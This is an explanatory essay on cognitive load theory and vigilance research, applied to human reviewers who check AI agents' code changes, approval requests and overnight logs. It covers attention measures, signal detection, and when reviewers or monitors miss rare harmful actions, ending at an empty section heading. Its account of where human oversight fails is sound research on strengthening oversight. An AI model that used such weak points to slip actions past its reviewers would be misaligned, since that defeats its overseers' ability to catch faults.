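# Cognitive load theory, reviewers' attention to AI outputs, and the effect of clarifying questions

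## What reviewing an AI's output involves and how attention to it is measured

Cognitive load theory, developed by the educational psychologist John Sweller, explains learning in terms of the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine what they are currently thinking about. It separates the demands of the material itself from the demands of how it is presented, and teachers use it to predict when a lesson will overwhelm a student. Researchers have begun to use the theory's terms to describe the work of people who check AI outputs, because these reviewers also have to hold a lot in mind, even though they are mostly not trying to learn.

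Does cognitive load theory predict how much attention a reviewer will give to what an AI system writes, recommends or does? And does that attention rise or fall when the AI asks the reviewer questions? The evidence for the theory comes from learning tasks, so we can't take the answers directly from the theory.

Laws and companies now rely on human reviewers as a safeguard, so it matters what reviewing involves and how reviewers' attention is measured. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. They warn that poor design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack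 the means to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only if it makes a tangible difference to outcomes. Testing whether an organisation's oversight is effective is harder than defining it. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments, which are costly to run in every setting. A checklist can establish that someone had the authority to stop a release, but finding out whether that person would have noticed a reason to stop it requires measurement.

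### One developer, three jobs

Code review is an everyday example of reviewing an AI's output. A coding agent is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf, and *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly review code they did not write. One of its examples is a bug in which a program accepts a name that consists only of spaces. The bug involves three passages of code. One trims the spaces, another lets the empty name through, and a third expects a default label for guests. Suppose a developer gives this bug to an agent, which returns forty changed lines and a short summary. Before she merges the change into the shared code, she has to decide whether it really rejects blank names, whether the guest label still works, and whether the agent has altered anything she did not ask about. She cannot answer these questions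 from any single line, so she must compare the passages with each other and with what she wanted.

Judging one long output differs from approving a stream of short requests, which the same developer may have done an hour earlier while the agent was still working. The agent kept stopping to ask permission to install a package, delete a folder or contact a server. Each request ran to a line or two, and most were harmless. The difficulty lies in coming back from other work, recalling what the agent was doing, and giving the thirtieth request the same care as the first. The decline in scrutiny over such a run is known as approval fatigue. A third kind of review is monitoring a system for rare faults, as when an agent runs overnight and a colleague watches its log for the one action in several thousand that he should stop. For most of the night he has almost nothing to work out, but he has to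 stay alert enough to notice that action when it appears.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew a similar distinction from a legal perspective. She separated human approval of AI output ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the option to intervene ("human on the loop"), and noted that monitoring may cover every output or only samples. Her scheme groups the forty-line change with the request to delete a folder, since both need approval. A theory about working memory should separate them, because reviewing the long change can exceed a reviewer's working memory, while approving one-line requests seldom will, and mistakes there probably have some other cause. An experiment on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others until someone has tested whether the results carry over.

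### Time, checks and faults found

Writers on the subject use "attention" for at least three things. One is the time a person spends on an output before accepting or rejecting it. Another is checking that could expose a fault, such as running the program and entering three spaces as a name. A third is the number of faults the person finds.

Time spent, relevant checking and faults found don't necessarily go together. The developer might spend ten minutes tidying variable names in the agent's change and never try a blank name. She might try it at once and have her answer in ten seconds. Or she might do everything right and still miss the fault because it is in a part of the system she has never seen. Reviewer attention here includes both the time spent and the relevant checking. Finding faults is the hoped-for result of that attention, but it also depends on what the reviewer knows and how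 well the faults are hidden.

### The measures and their weaknesses

Review time is the easiest measure to record, because software can log when an output appears and when the person decides. But a review may be slow because of careful reading, distraction or a phone call, and it may be fast because the reviewer is an expert. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in development of how well people work with AI. The test records time but leaves it out of the score, because a candidate who passes on the AI's answer without reading it will always be the fastest. Review time is most useful when an experimenter randomly assigns people to two conditions and shows both groups comparable outputs.

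Logs of sources opened and tests run come closer to measuring checking, but a logged check may have no bearing on the fault. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave participants AI recommendations for everyday decisions, and some recommendations broke a requirement in the participant's written brief. Each paragraph had a badge that opened its sources, but the sources agreed with the faulty paragraphs. For example, if the brief requires a lock to be installed within a week and the AI recommends an installer who is free in ten days, the installer's page will confirm the ten days. A person can find the problem only by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which they can do without clicking on anything. A log can therefore include source checks that could not reveal the fault and omit the comparison that did. Similarly, a log of tests run can include a software test that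 passes whether or not the bug is there.

Other instruments measure workload, which in human factors (the study of people working with machines) means how demanding a task is. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare all fifteen pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that is closer to their own idea of workload. These choices determine how much each scale counts toward the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and average the ratings. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 29 studies comparing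 the two versions. The simpler version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers could seemingly use either.

Hart, who created the questionnaire with Lowell Staveland, describes several limits. A hard task can affect how people rate the next one. Raters also adjust how they use the scale to fit the tasks in the experiment. Ratings may not match performance, since a person can do well under a very high workload. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, add that people usually fill in the form after the task, so it captures only what they remember. In studies of reviewers, a low rating is also hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who found the output easy to check or from someone who hardly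 checked it.

The detection-response task measures a person's spare capacity while they work, so it doesn't rely on memory. In the procedure for drivers that Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018) describe in *Detection-Response Task*, the driver sees a light, hears a tone or feels a buzz every three to five seconds, and presses a button attached to a finger. A response counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. Slower responses and more missed signals suggest that the main task is taking up more of the driver's capacity. White and colleagues used the method with students reading Java code. They chose a small vibrating motor on the shoulder or arm because a light would have competed with the reading.

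One difficulty is that students cannot easily press the button while typing a question to an AI, and in that experiment only the students with AI help did any typing. White and colleagues removed those stretches, about 2.6 per cent of the observations, which would otherwise have exaggerated the load of using AI. The task itself is also an interruption. Stojmenova and Sodnik report that drivers held their speed less steadily while answering the signals. The hardest problem is interpreting slow responses, because overload and boredom both slow people down, as Biondi (2024) points out in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*. Researchers have recorded slower responses in drivers of partly automated cars, which some attribute to a heavier workload and others, including Biondi's own team, to a lighter one. He recommends collecting a second kind of evidence, such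 as ratings or brain recordings. That seems right for reviewers too, since dense code can overload them and an empty log can bore them.

Eye tracking shows where a reviewer looks. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), a study of engineers reviewing code, defines a fixation as the eye resting on one point for more than 200 milliseconds. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. The study uses total fixation time to measure the length of the review, and treats short saccades as a sign of close inspection and long ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. Albarazi and colleagues make a weaker claim for their webcam tool, saying that its records of viewed lines "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding."

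Research on road safety supports their caution. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle 16 times, and in 11 of those cases they had looked at it, at least briefly. They had looked at it for about as long as at motorcycles they did report. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* includes cases where inattention leaves a person aware that something is there but unable to recognise it. *Errors in visual search* uses eye tracking to separate failures of recognition from misses in which the searcher's eyes never went near the target. Gaze is therefore stronger evidence of neglect than of attention. If the developer's eyes never reached the faulty line, she did not check it by reading, but even if they did reach it, she may not have checked it.

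To measure whether reviewers find faults, experimenters plant a known error in an output and count how many people object to it. The detection rate depends on the type of fault as well as on the reviewer. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared a recommendation that broke a stated requirement with one that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the contradiction. The team used only broken requirements in the main experiment, because a fault that almost nobody finds can't be used to tell whether one condition is better than another.

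Planting errors is also hard to do well. Peh and colleagues tried instructing the AI model to state a falsehood, but it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planted error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, and they copy kinds that are common in machine-written summaries, such as a statement the source doesn't support. Zheng and colleagues left the word "error" out of their instructions because it would have alerted participants. Even so, two of every three recommendations in their experiment contained an error. Reviewers of a good system see errors far less often and may have stopped expecting them.

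### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to object

Counting the faults a reviewer catches is not enough to measure attention, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch them all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, addresses this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Here, the signal is a fault. Objecting to a faulty output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Objecting to a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a "correct rejection", because the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that there is a fault.

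From the hit rate *H* (the share of faulty outputs the reviewer objects to) and the false-alarm rate *FA* (the share of sound ones), one can calculate two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, *c*, describes how readily the reviewer calls an output faulty. A reviewer with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence before objecting.

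Take two reviewers who each see a hundred faulty outputs and a hundred sound ones. The first catches 50 of the faults and objects to 5 of the sound outputs. The second catches 95 and objects to 50. Each makes 145 correct decisions out of 200, and each has a sensitivity of about 1.64. Yet the first has a criterion of +0.82 and lets through ten times as many faults as the second, whose criterion is −0.82. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, warn that equal accuracy can conceal just such a difference. (In their experiment the signal was a matching theme in a set of words, so a low criterion there means accepting a match on thin evidence. Where the signal is a fault, it means being quick to object.)

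Which criterion is right depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{faulty})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The *V*s are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, the *C*s are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and β\* is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the change is faulty than if it is sound before the reviewer should object. If one change in fifty is faulty and all the values and costs are equal, the threshold is 49. If the faults are just as rare but the stakes for a faulty change, *V*<sub>H</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>, are 49 times those for a sound one, the threshold falls to 1. In safety review, faults are often both rare and very costly to miss. Rarity raises the threshold and the cost of a miss lowers it, so a reviewer who has adjusted only to the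 rarity will let too much through.

These calculations require a fair number of both sound and faulty outputs. A reviewer who catches two planted errors out of two has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. This makes *z* finite, but two errors are still little evidence for judging a reviewer.

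### Questions an AI can put to a reviewer

An AI asks a clarifying question before it answers or acts, to learn what the person wants. For the blank names, it might ask, "Should the form reject an empty name, or replace it with the guest label?" Either reply is legitimate. Zheng and colleagues wrote their questions this way. Each question offered two options, both with a benefit and a drawback, and neither was the correct one. One question was, in effect, whether the participant would rather install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it.

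A checking question asks the person to reason about an output or test it, as in "What will this function return if the name is three spaces?" That question has a right answer, which the developer can find only by reading the code or running it. Checking questions may come from the AI, a colleague, or a form that the company attaches to every change. Zheng and colleagues expressly distinguish these questions from the clarifying questions they study.

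The developer can grant a request for approval, such as "May I delete the old customer table?", with one keystroke, even if she has not looked at what is in the table.

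## What cognitive load theory says, and what it predicts for a reviewer

Cognitive load theory began as an explanation of why people can solve problems without learning from them. In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller traces it to an experiment with number puzzles that he and his colleagues published in 1982. *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory* (Sweller, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. University students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, while a computer did the arithmetic. To get from 31 to 3, for example, a student could go through 93, 24 and 72. The puzzles took between two and ten moves, and the same rule solved them all, which was to alternate the two operations, starting with multiplication. Most students solved the puzzles with little difficulty, but very few noticed the rule.

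Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, blamed solvers' use of means-ends analysis, in which a person compares the current state of a problem with the goal and looks for a move that narrows the gap. In the number puzzle, the student has to keep in mind the current number, the target, the difference between them and the available moves, which leaves little room for comparing this move with the last one. The student reaches the target but has no capacity left to build a schema, organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person recognise a type of problem and the moves that solve it.

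Until 1988, Sweller explained his results mainly in terms of attention, according to *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, an essay on the theory's history. Cognitive load then took its place. This change affects what the theory can predict about reviewers. A theory of load, the demand a task makes on a person, can predict when a review will be too much for someone, but predicting how much attention they will give it requires a further assumption about how hard they try.

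### Elements that a person must hold together

*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes working memory as able to hold only a little new information, and only briefly. These limits effectively disappear when people draw on organised knowledge from long-term memory. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while someone learning to read English has to piece together a row of squiggles. So the complexity of a text or problem depends partly on what the person already knows.

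The theory describes this complexity as element interactivity, the number of items a person must hold in mind together because each affects the others. A long list of foreign words may be hard to learn, but the learner can study the words one at a time. In the equation (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*, a change to one part usually affects the rest. A beginner therefore has to consider all the symbols together, while someone who knows algebra well sees a single familiar problem.

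Intrinsic load is the demand on working memory that comes from the material itself, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented or how the task is arranged. For the developer checking the blank-name fix, the three interacting passages of code create intrinsic load, though less if she wrote them herself. Having to keep switching between three files to read them would add extraneous load. Both kinds of load use the same limited working memory, so more of one leaves less room for the other.

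### Worked examples, split attention and expertise

If solving problems uses up the capacity that learning needs, beginners should learn more from studying solutions. In the 1980s, Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this in algebra. Students who studied worked examples did better on later tests than students who solved the same problems themselves, and the result held up in several experiments. But when Sweller's group tried geometry and physics, worked examples showed no advantage, and for several years the group could not reproduce the algebra result in those subjects.

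They eventually found the reason in the layout. A worked example in geometry usually has a diagram with a list of statements underneath, such as "angle ABC = angle XYZ". The student reads a statement, searches the diagram for the angle, and returns to the list while trying to follow the proof. When the researchers moved each statement next to its angle, students again learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. People learn less when they have to combine separate sources that make no sense alone, which is called the split-attention effect.

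This remedy doesn't always work. Paul Chandler and Sweller used a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs, with sentences describing the same flow. Moving the sentences into the diagram didn't help students, but deleting them did. The diagram and the sentences could each be understood alone, and students spent effort discovering that the two matched. Sweller calls this the redundancy effect.

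The benefit of worked examples also shrinks and then disappears as students gain knowledge. It can eventually reverse, so that more advanced students learn more by solving problems themselves. In this "expertise reversal", guidance that a beginner needs becomes extra material that an expert has to process.

### Germane load, old and new

Added load sometimes helped learning. In 1994, Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer had students practise geometry on problems that were either similar or varied. Variety increased the load. As they had predicted, it helped students studying worked examples, who had capacity to spare, but not those solving conventional problems, whose working memory was already heavily loaded.

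In 1998, Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas introduced the term "germane load" for the useful kind of load, the effort spent building lasting knowledge. They counted it toward total load, along with intrinsic and extraneous load, and supposed that it could take up the capacity freed when a teacher reduced extraneous load. If it did, total load should have stayed the same after such a reduction, but many studies recorded a fall.

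In 2010, Sweller removed germane load from the sum, a change he and his colleagues restated in 2019. Total load is now intrinsic plus extraneous load, and "germane" describes the working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load. Sweller admits that the original idea did not come from data. It had seemed plausible and interesting, but over the years it generated no effects of its own.

A good question from an AI might add to a reviewer's germane load under the older definition, but under the revised one it can only direct the reviewer's working memory toward or away from the parts of the output that matter.

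### Sorting the load after the result

Researchers often decide which kind of load was present only after they have seen who learned more. de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, gives several examples. When students who practised on varied problems reported more load and did better, the 1998 article concluded that the extra load must have been germane. In another study, students learning to troubleshoot a distillery system also benefited from variety, but reported no extra load. When students who drew their own diagrams learned less than students who received finished ones, the researchers blamed extraneous load. De Jong points out that drawing might have been the right kind of work, but too much of it. If researchers call load germane whenever it helps learning and extraneous whenever it hurts, no result can count against the theory.

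Measurement has not settled the matter. In many of the studies de Jong reviewed, researchers did not measure load but inferred from low test scores that it had been high. In others, they asked students for a single rating of either effort or difficulty, on scales of different lengths. The best-performing group in one study rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while the worst-performing group in another rated its load at 2.5. A ten-item questionnaire by Jimmie Leppink and colleagues has since shown some promise in separating intrinsic from extraneous load, though Sweller and colleagues say it needs more testing.

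Research on AI has the same problem. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed 55 students who wrote three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the programs, against 69 per cent for the web-search group. But the ChatGPT group recalled less about the tasks, both immediately (41 against 53 per cent) and two days later (39 against 52 per cent). Between the first task and the later ones, the ChatGPT group's ratings of mental effort rose by about one point on a nine-point scale, while the web-search group's rose by more than two.

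Bergh and Vassar conclude that the effort ChatGPT saved "appears to have been germane rather than extraneous or intrinsic", but none of their instruments measured germane load. The ratings covered effort as a whole, and the pupil and heart-rate recordings showed no reliable difference in how load changed over the tasks. They inferred the type of load from the recall scores. If the ChatGPT group had remembered more, the same effort ratings could have supported the opposite conclusion, that the tool had removed extraneous load. The ChatGPT group may also have remembered less simply because it spent less time on the tasks, 16 minutes compared with 24 for the other group. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they cannot separate depth of engagement from time spent.

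Sweller defends the theory by arguing that failed predictions have made it more precise. In his best example, students usually learned more from a diagram with spoken text than from one with written text, but some experiments found the reverse. Wayne Leahy and Sweller suspected that long passages of speech were overloading students, because each sentence is gone when the next begins. In a second experiment, which was a fair test because it could have contradicted their explanation, they shortened the passages and the advantage of speech returned.

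Supporters can also point to the quality of the research. Martella, Lawson and Robinson surveyed articles from 2020 and 2023 in six journals and found that most studies of the theory used rigorous designs, according to a summary on Landmark College's research blog. The education writer Stephen Downes doubts that anyone can prove a theory that changes whenever the data contradict it. *Revisiting cognitive load theory*, a critique from medical education, questions the theory's usefulness in complex fields generally.

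Randomised experiments can show that moving text into a diagram helps students, but they can't show that extraneous load was the reason unless someone has measured that load. Sweller concedes that element interactivity can only be estimated, because measuring it accurately would require knowing exactly what is in each person's long-term memory. Anyone who applies the theory to reviewers should therefore count the elements and classify the loads before seeing the results.

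### Whether mental effort uses up working memory

For its first thirty years, the theory treated a person's working memory capacity as fixed, apart from the effect of what they knew, and did not account for fatigue. In 2018, *Extending Cognitive Load Theory to Incorporate Working Memory Resource Depletion*, by Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, proposed that hard mental work temporarily reduces capacity and that rest restores it.

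In their first experiment, two classes of ten-year-olds in Chengdu, China, learned to add fractions. One class had 15 minutes of instruction in a single session and took a working memory test straight afterwards. The other had five minutes a day for three days and took the test on the fourth day. In the test, the children judged whether equations were correct while remembering the first digit of each one.

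| | One session | Spread over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Digits remembered | 47% | 78% |
| Equations judged correctly | 80% | 91% |
| Score on the fractions test | 46% | 75% |

The result is less secure than these differences suggest. Chen and colleagues assigned whole classes to the two schedules and excluded 31 of the 85 children for writing the digits down. In a second experiment, each class followed both schedules, one for each of two topics. The children again judged more equations correctly after spaced lessons, but the number of digits they remembered did not differ significantly. In both experiments, the rested children took the test a day after their last lesson, so we can't tell what a ten-minute break would have done.

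Later results are mixed. *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory* (Chen, Kai Yin Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 341 people. Material with more interacting elements depleted working memory more, and complex material depleted it in less knowledgeable learners but not in more knowledgeable ones. In *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion*, Chan, Chen and Paas (2025) found no depletion in either of two experiments, even with complex material. They suggest that the learners may already have had schemas that reduced the load. That may be true, but it is another explanation proposed after the result was known. Ouhao Chen and Paas co-wrote all three papers, so other researchers also need to test the idea.

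### Two travel plans

Suppose an AI assistant plans a four-day city break. One traveller has given it three requirements: the hotel must have a lift, the outward flight must leave after nine in the morning, and the restaurant on the last evening must serve vegetarian food. To check the plan, she compares each requirement with one detail of it. The check involves six elements, but she never has to think about more than two at once, because the lift doesn't affect the flight or the food.

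A second traveller requires only that his trip cost no more than €900. His plan lists flights at €310, a hotel at €360, two train tickets between the airport and the city at €10 in total, a museum pass at €60 and meals at €150. The listed total is €890, which is within his limit. But his flight lands at half past midnight, after the last train, so he will have to replace a €5 train ticket with a €35 taxi, which brings the total to €920.

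To discover this, he has to connect the landing time, the time of the last train, the taxi fare, the train fare it replaces, the total and the limit. These are also six elements, but here they all affect one judgement. Every price in the plan is correct, so he could check each line and find nothing wrong. The theory predicts that reviewers will notice a hotel without a lift and miss the taxi.

The number of elements depends on how he reviews the plan. He can add up the prices with a running total, holding two numbers at a time, or let a spreadsheet do it. He can write down the landing time instead of remembering it. If he often takes late flights, "late arrival, so taxi" may be a single element for him. Two researchers could easily get different counts. Comparing two versions of the same plan, with similar reviewers and the same tools, would be safer than declaring that six elements are too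 many.

People can miss a fault even when the count is low. Most people in the pilot by Zheng and colleagues missed the broken requirement. Finding such a fault usually takes only one comparison, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

### Predictions for layout, expertise and time

Split attention gives the clearest prediction about layout. Reviewers should find more faults when the details they need to compare are side by side, and the benefit should be greatest when many elements interact. Putting the landing time, the last train and the taxi fare on one line should help the second traveller a good deal, but the first traveller would gain only a little from seeing the word "lift" next to the hotel's name. An agent's log should be easier to check if it stays on the screen than if it scrolls away, for the same reason that long speech is harder to follow than text.

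Large outputs may need reviewing in stages. Learners who first studied the separate elements of very complex material, and then how they fit together, did better than learners who saw the full material twice. A reviewer might likewise read each changed function before considering how the functions work together. A second reviewer should be worthwhile only for a complicated change, because groups learn more efficiently than individuals only when the load is high enough to justify the effort of coordinating.

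The redundancy effect is harder to apply. It seems to imply that a coding agent should leave out its summary when the code already shows what changed, but this holds only where the repeated information can't be wrong. Unlike a student reading a diagram and its text, a reviewer can't assume that the two sources agree. If the summary describes a change that the code doesn't make, she finds out by comparing them. That comparison is part of the material she has to judge, so its load is intrinsic.

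Experienced reviewers should do better than novices on faults that involve many elements, and only slightly better on simple ones. Step-by-step explanations should help novices and hinder experts. But experience can also mislead. In Sweller's own puzzle experiment, the few students who had learned the alternating rule tried to use it even on a problem they could have solved by multiplying by 3 twice. Similarly, an expert whose schemas make it quick to recognise a familiar pattern in an AI's code may fail to notice that the pattern doesn't fit this case.

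The depletion hypothesis predicts that reviewers will miss more faults after a long stretch of complex outputs, that novices will decline sooner than experts, and that rest will help. It doesn't specify how long the stretch or the rest must be. Switching to different material might help as much as resting. In experiments by Karl Healey and colleagues, people who had spent time ignoring words did worse on a memory test with words, but not on one with arrows. Depletion is a poor explanation for approval fatigue, though, because one-line requests put so little load on working memory. Boredom from too little load is a separate problem, which the experiments on watching for rare faults address.

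### When a question is germane

Whether a question from the AI helps should depend on what the reviewer has to think about to answer it. Suppose the assistant asks the second traveller, "Your flight lands at half past midnight. How will you get to the hotel?" To answer, he has to put the landing time together with the train times, two of the elements that make up the fault. This is a germane use of working memory, in the newer sense of "germane". If the assistant instead interrupts his adding up to ask whether he would like a window seat, the question adds extraneous load, because he has to drop the running total, answer, and start again.

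Research on learning offers some support for the germane case. Sweller and colleagues note that students often just skim worked examples. One remedy is to leave out part of the solution, so that students have to understand the rest to complete it. Another is to prompt them to explain the steps to themselves. Both can improve learning, but prompts help only if the total load stays within the student's capacity. By analogy, a checking question should help a reviewer who has capacity to spare and hurt one who is already struggling to keep track of the output. The same question would distract an expert who has already made the check.

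The theory's prediction for clarifying questions is less definite. Before drawing up the plan, the assistant might ask, "Would you rather arrive late or pay more for an earlier flight?" The answer could prevent the fault. Answering could also make the later review easier, because the traveller has already thought about arrival times, but it gives him a preference to remember and compare with the plan. The theory can't predict which effect will be larger until someone has counted the elements in the review with and without the question.

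An experimenter could easily repeat the mistake that de Jong describes by calling a question germane because it worked. Classifying questions in advance would avoid this. A question would count as germane if answering it requires at least two of the elements that the planted error connects, and as extraneous if the reviewer can answer it without any of them. Experiments and transcripts that measure load during review can then show whether the distinction predicts anything.

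### How review differs from learning

The experiments behind cognitive load theory mostly test what students have learned, whereas a reviewer has to reach the right decision now and may forget the output the next day. The theory's predictions about layout still apply fairly well to reviewers, because they depend mainly on how much a person can compare at once. The predictions drawn from worked examples and prompts to self-explain are less certain, because those methods work by building knowledge. They may improve what people remember without helping them find more faults during the review.

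Teaching materials are also normally correct, and students usually find out when they have made a mistake. In the Chengdu experiments, the correct answer appeared after each practice problem. A reviewer sees outputs that are mostly right but sometimes wrong, and she may never find out that she accepted a faulty one. She therefore has fewer chances to build schemas for the faults she is supposed to catch. This weakens the prediction that experience will help, at least for a reviewer who has approved many outputs without learning which ones failed.

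Duration matters most for the predictions about tiring. The children spent fifteen minutes on fractions, which is weak evidence about a developer who reviews code all afternoon or a colleague who watches a log all night. Unlike the children, a reviewer can also often choose when to pause.

Finally, all these predictions assume that the person is trying. De Jong, discussing the older form of the theory, suggests that germane load could be described as spare capacity that learners can use as they choose, and therefore as effort. The newer form doesn't treat that choice separately. According to Sweller, intrinsic and extraneous load determine the resources that a person needs to devote to learning. The person may still not devote them. Children in a mathematics lesson have a teacher and an upcoming test to give them reasons to try, but a traveller can accept a plan with one tap. If he has already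 decided to accept it, it will make no difference whether the taxi fare is beside the landing time or three pages away.

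## Experiments on watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance, and the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. A colleague who watches a coding agent's log overnight has much the same job. Load theory doesn't obviously explain the decrement, because watching for blips demands very little of working memory.

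### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth imitated the radar operators' work with a kind of clock. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which participants had to report. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, while other accounts put it at 12 in each half-hour. Either way, no more than about one movement in a hundred was a skip.

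The task looked easy, but participants missed more skips after the first half-hour. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which reviews this research for its relevance to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. Participants who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour of watching recovered fully. In a two-hour version, participants did worse overall when they had to wait for a telephone call while watching. When the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, they improved sharply. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where the experimenters had told participants to expect more signals. This warning did not affect their performance.

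*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that telling participants how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. The telephone message also urged its listeners to try, so its benefit may have come mostly from the interruption.

Some people's detection rates fell much more than others'. A 1980 report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites an early study by Mackworth in which people who detected 92 per cent of signals in the first hour averaged 87 per cent afterwards, while those who began at 70 per cent fell below 50 per cent. A small average decline can therefore hide the fact that some watchers miss more than half the signals.

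### When detection falls, and by how much

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared the results of 37 studies that used simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also criticized the studies' methods. Few had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and most had given them too little practice. Many reported averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. According to the National Academies chapter, at least half the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes, and it can begin within the first few minutes if the task is especially demanding.

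These curves describe groups, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow them closely. A rule that everyone should stop watching after half an hour would therefore suit some people much better than others.

A lower detection rate may reflect either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion for reporting a fault. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) notes that many vigilance tasks can't reliably separate the two because they produce too few false alarms.

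Klein and Feltmate describe a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which some participants listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. Others heard a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each tone with one they remembered. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Sensitivity declined only in people who had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate. The criterion became stricter in all four conditions.

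This is some of the best evidence for load theory from vigilance research, because sensitivity declined only when people had to hold something in memory and had little time between events. But a larger analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that memory load and speed don't combine in the same way for every kind of material. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured in units of the random variation in people's scores. When people compared sights or sounds from memory, the predicted fall grew from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared letters or digits from memory, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted fall. Reviewers of AI outputs also mostly read symbols.

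David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity were not real. If a watcher makes almost no false alarms at the start, the false-alarm rate can barely fall when the criterion becomes stricter. Only the hits decline, and the standard formula shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to report words for four-legged animals and included occasional words for other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

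Other researchers disputed their reading of the literature. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a different method, measuring detection at several signal strengths early and late in the watch. They found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, when people failed to respond however strong the signal was. But Klein and Feltmate report that when another team applied the method to a large existing dataset, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. They conclude that researchers should still look for losses of sensitivity, but with methods that can't produce them artificially.

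When someone is watching a log, it matters which of these occurs. If the watcher's sensitivity has fallen, he needs a clearer display or an easier comparison. If his criterion is stricter, he may have read the harmful command and decided that it was probably harmless. If his attention has lapsed, he hasn't taken the command in, and a better display will help only if it regains his attention.

### Hard work or too little to do

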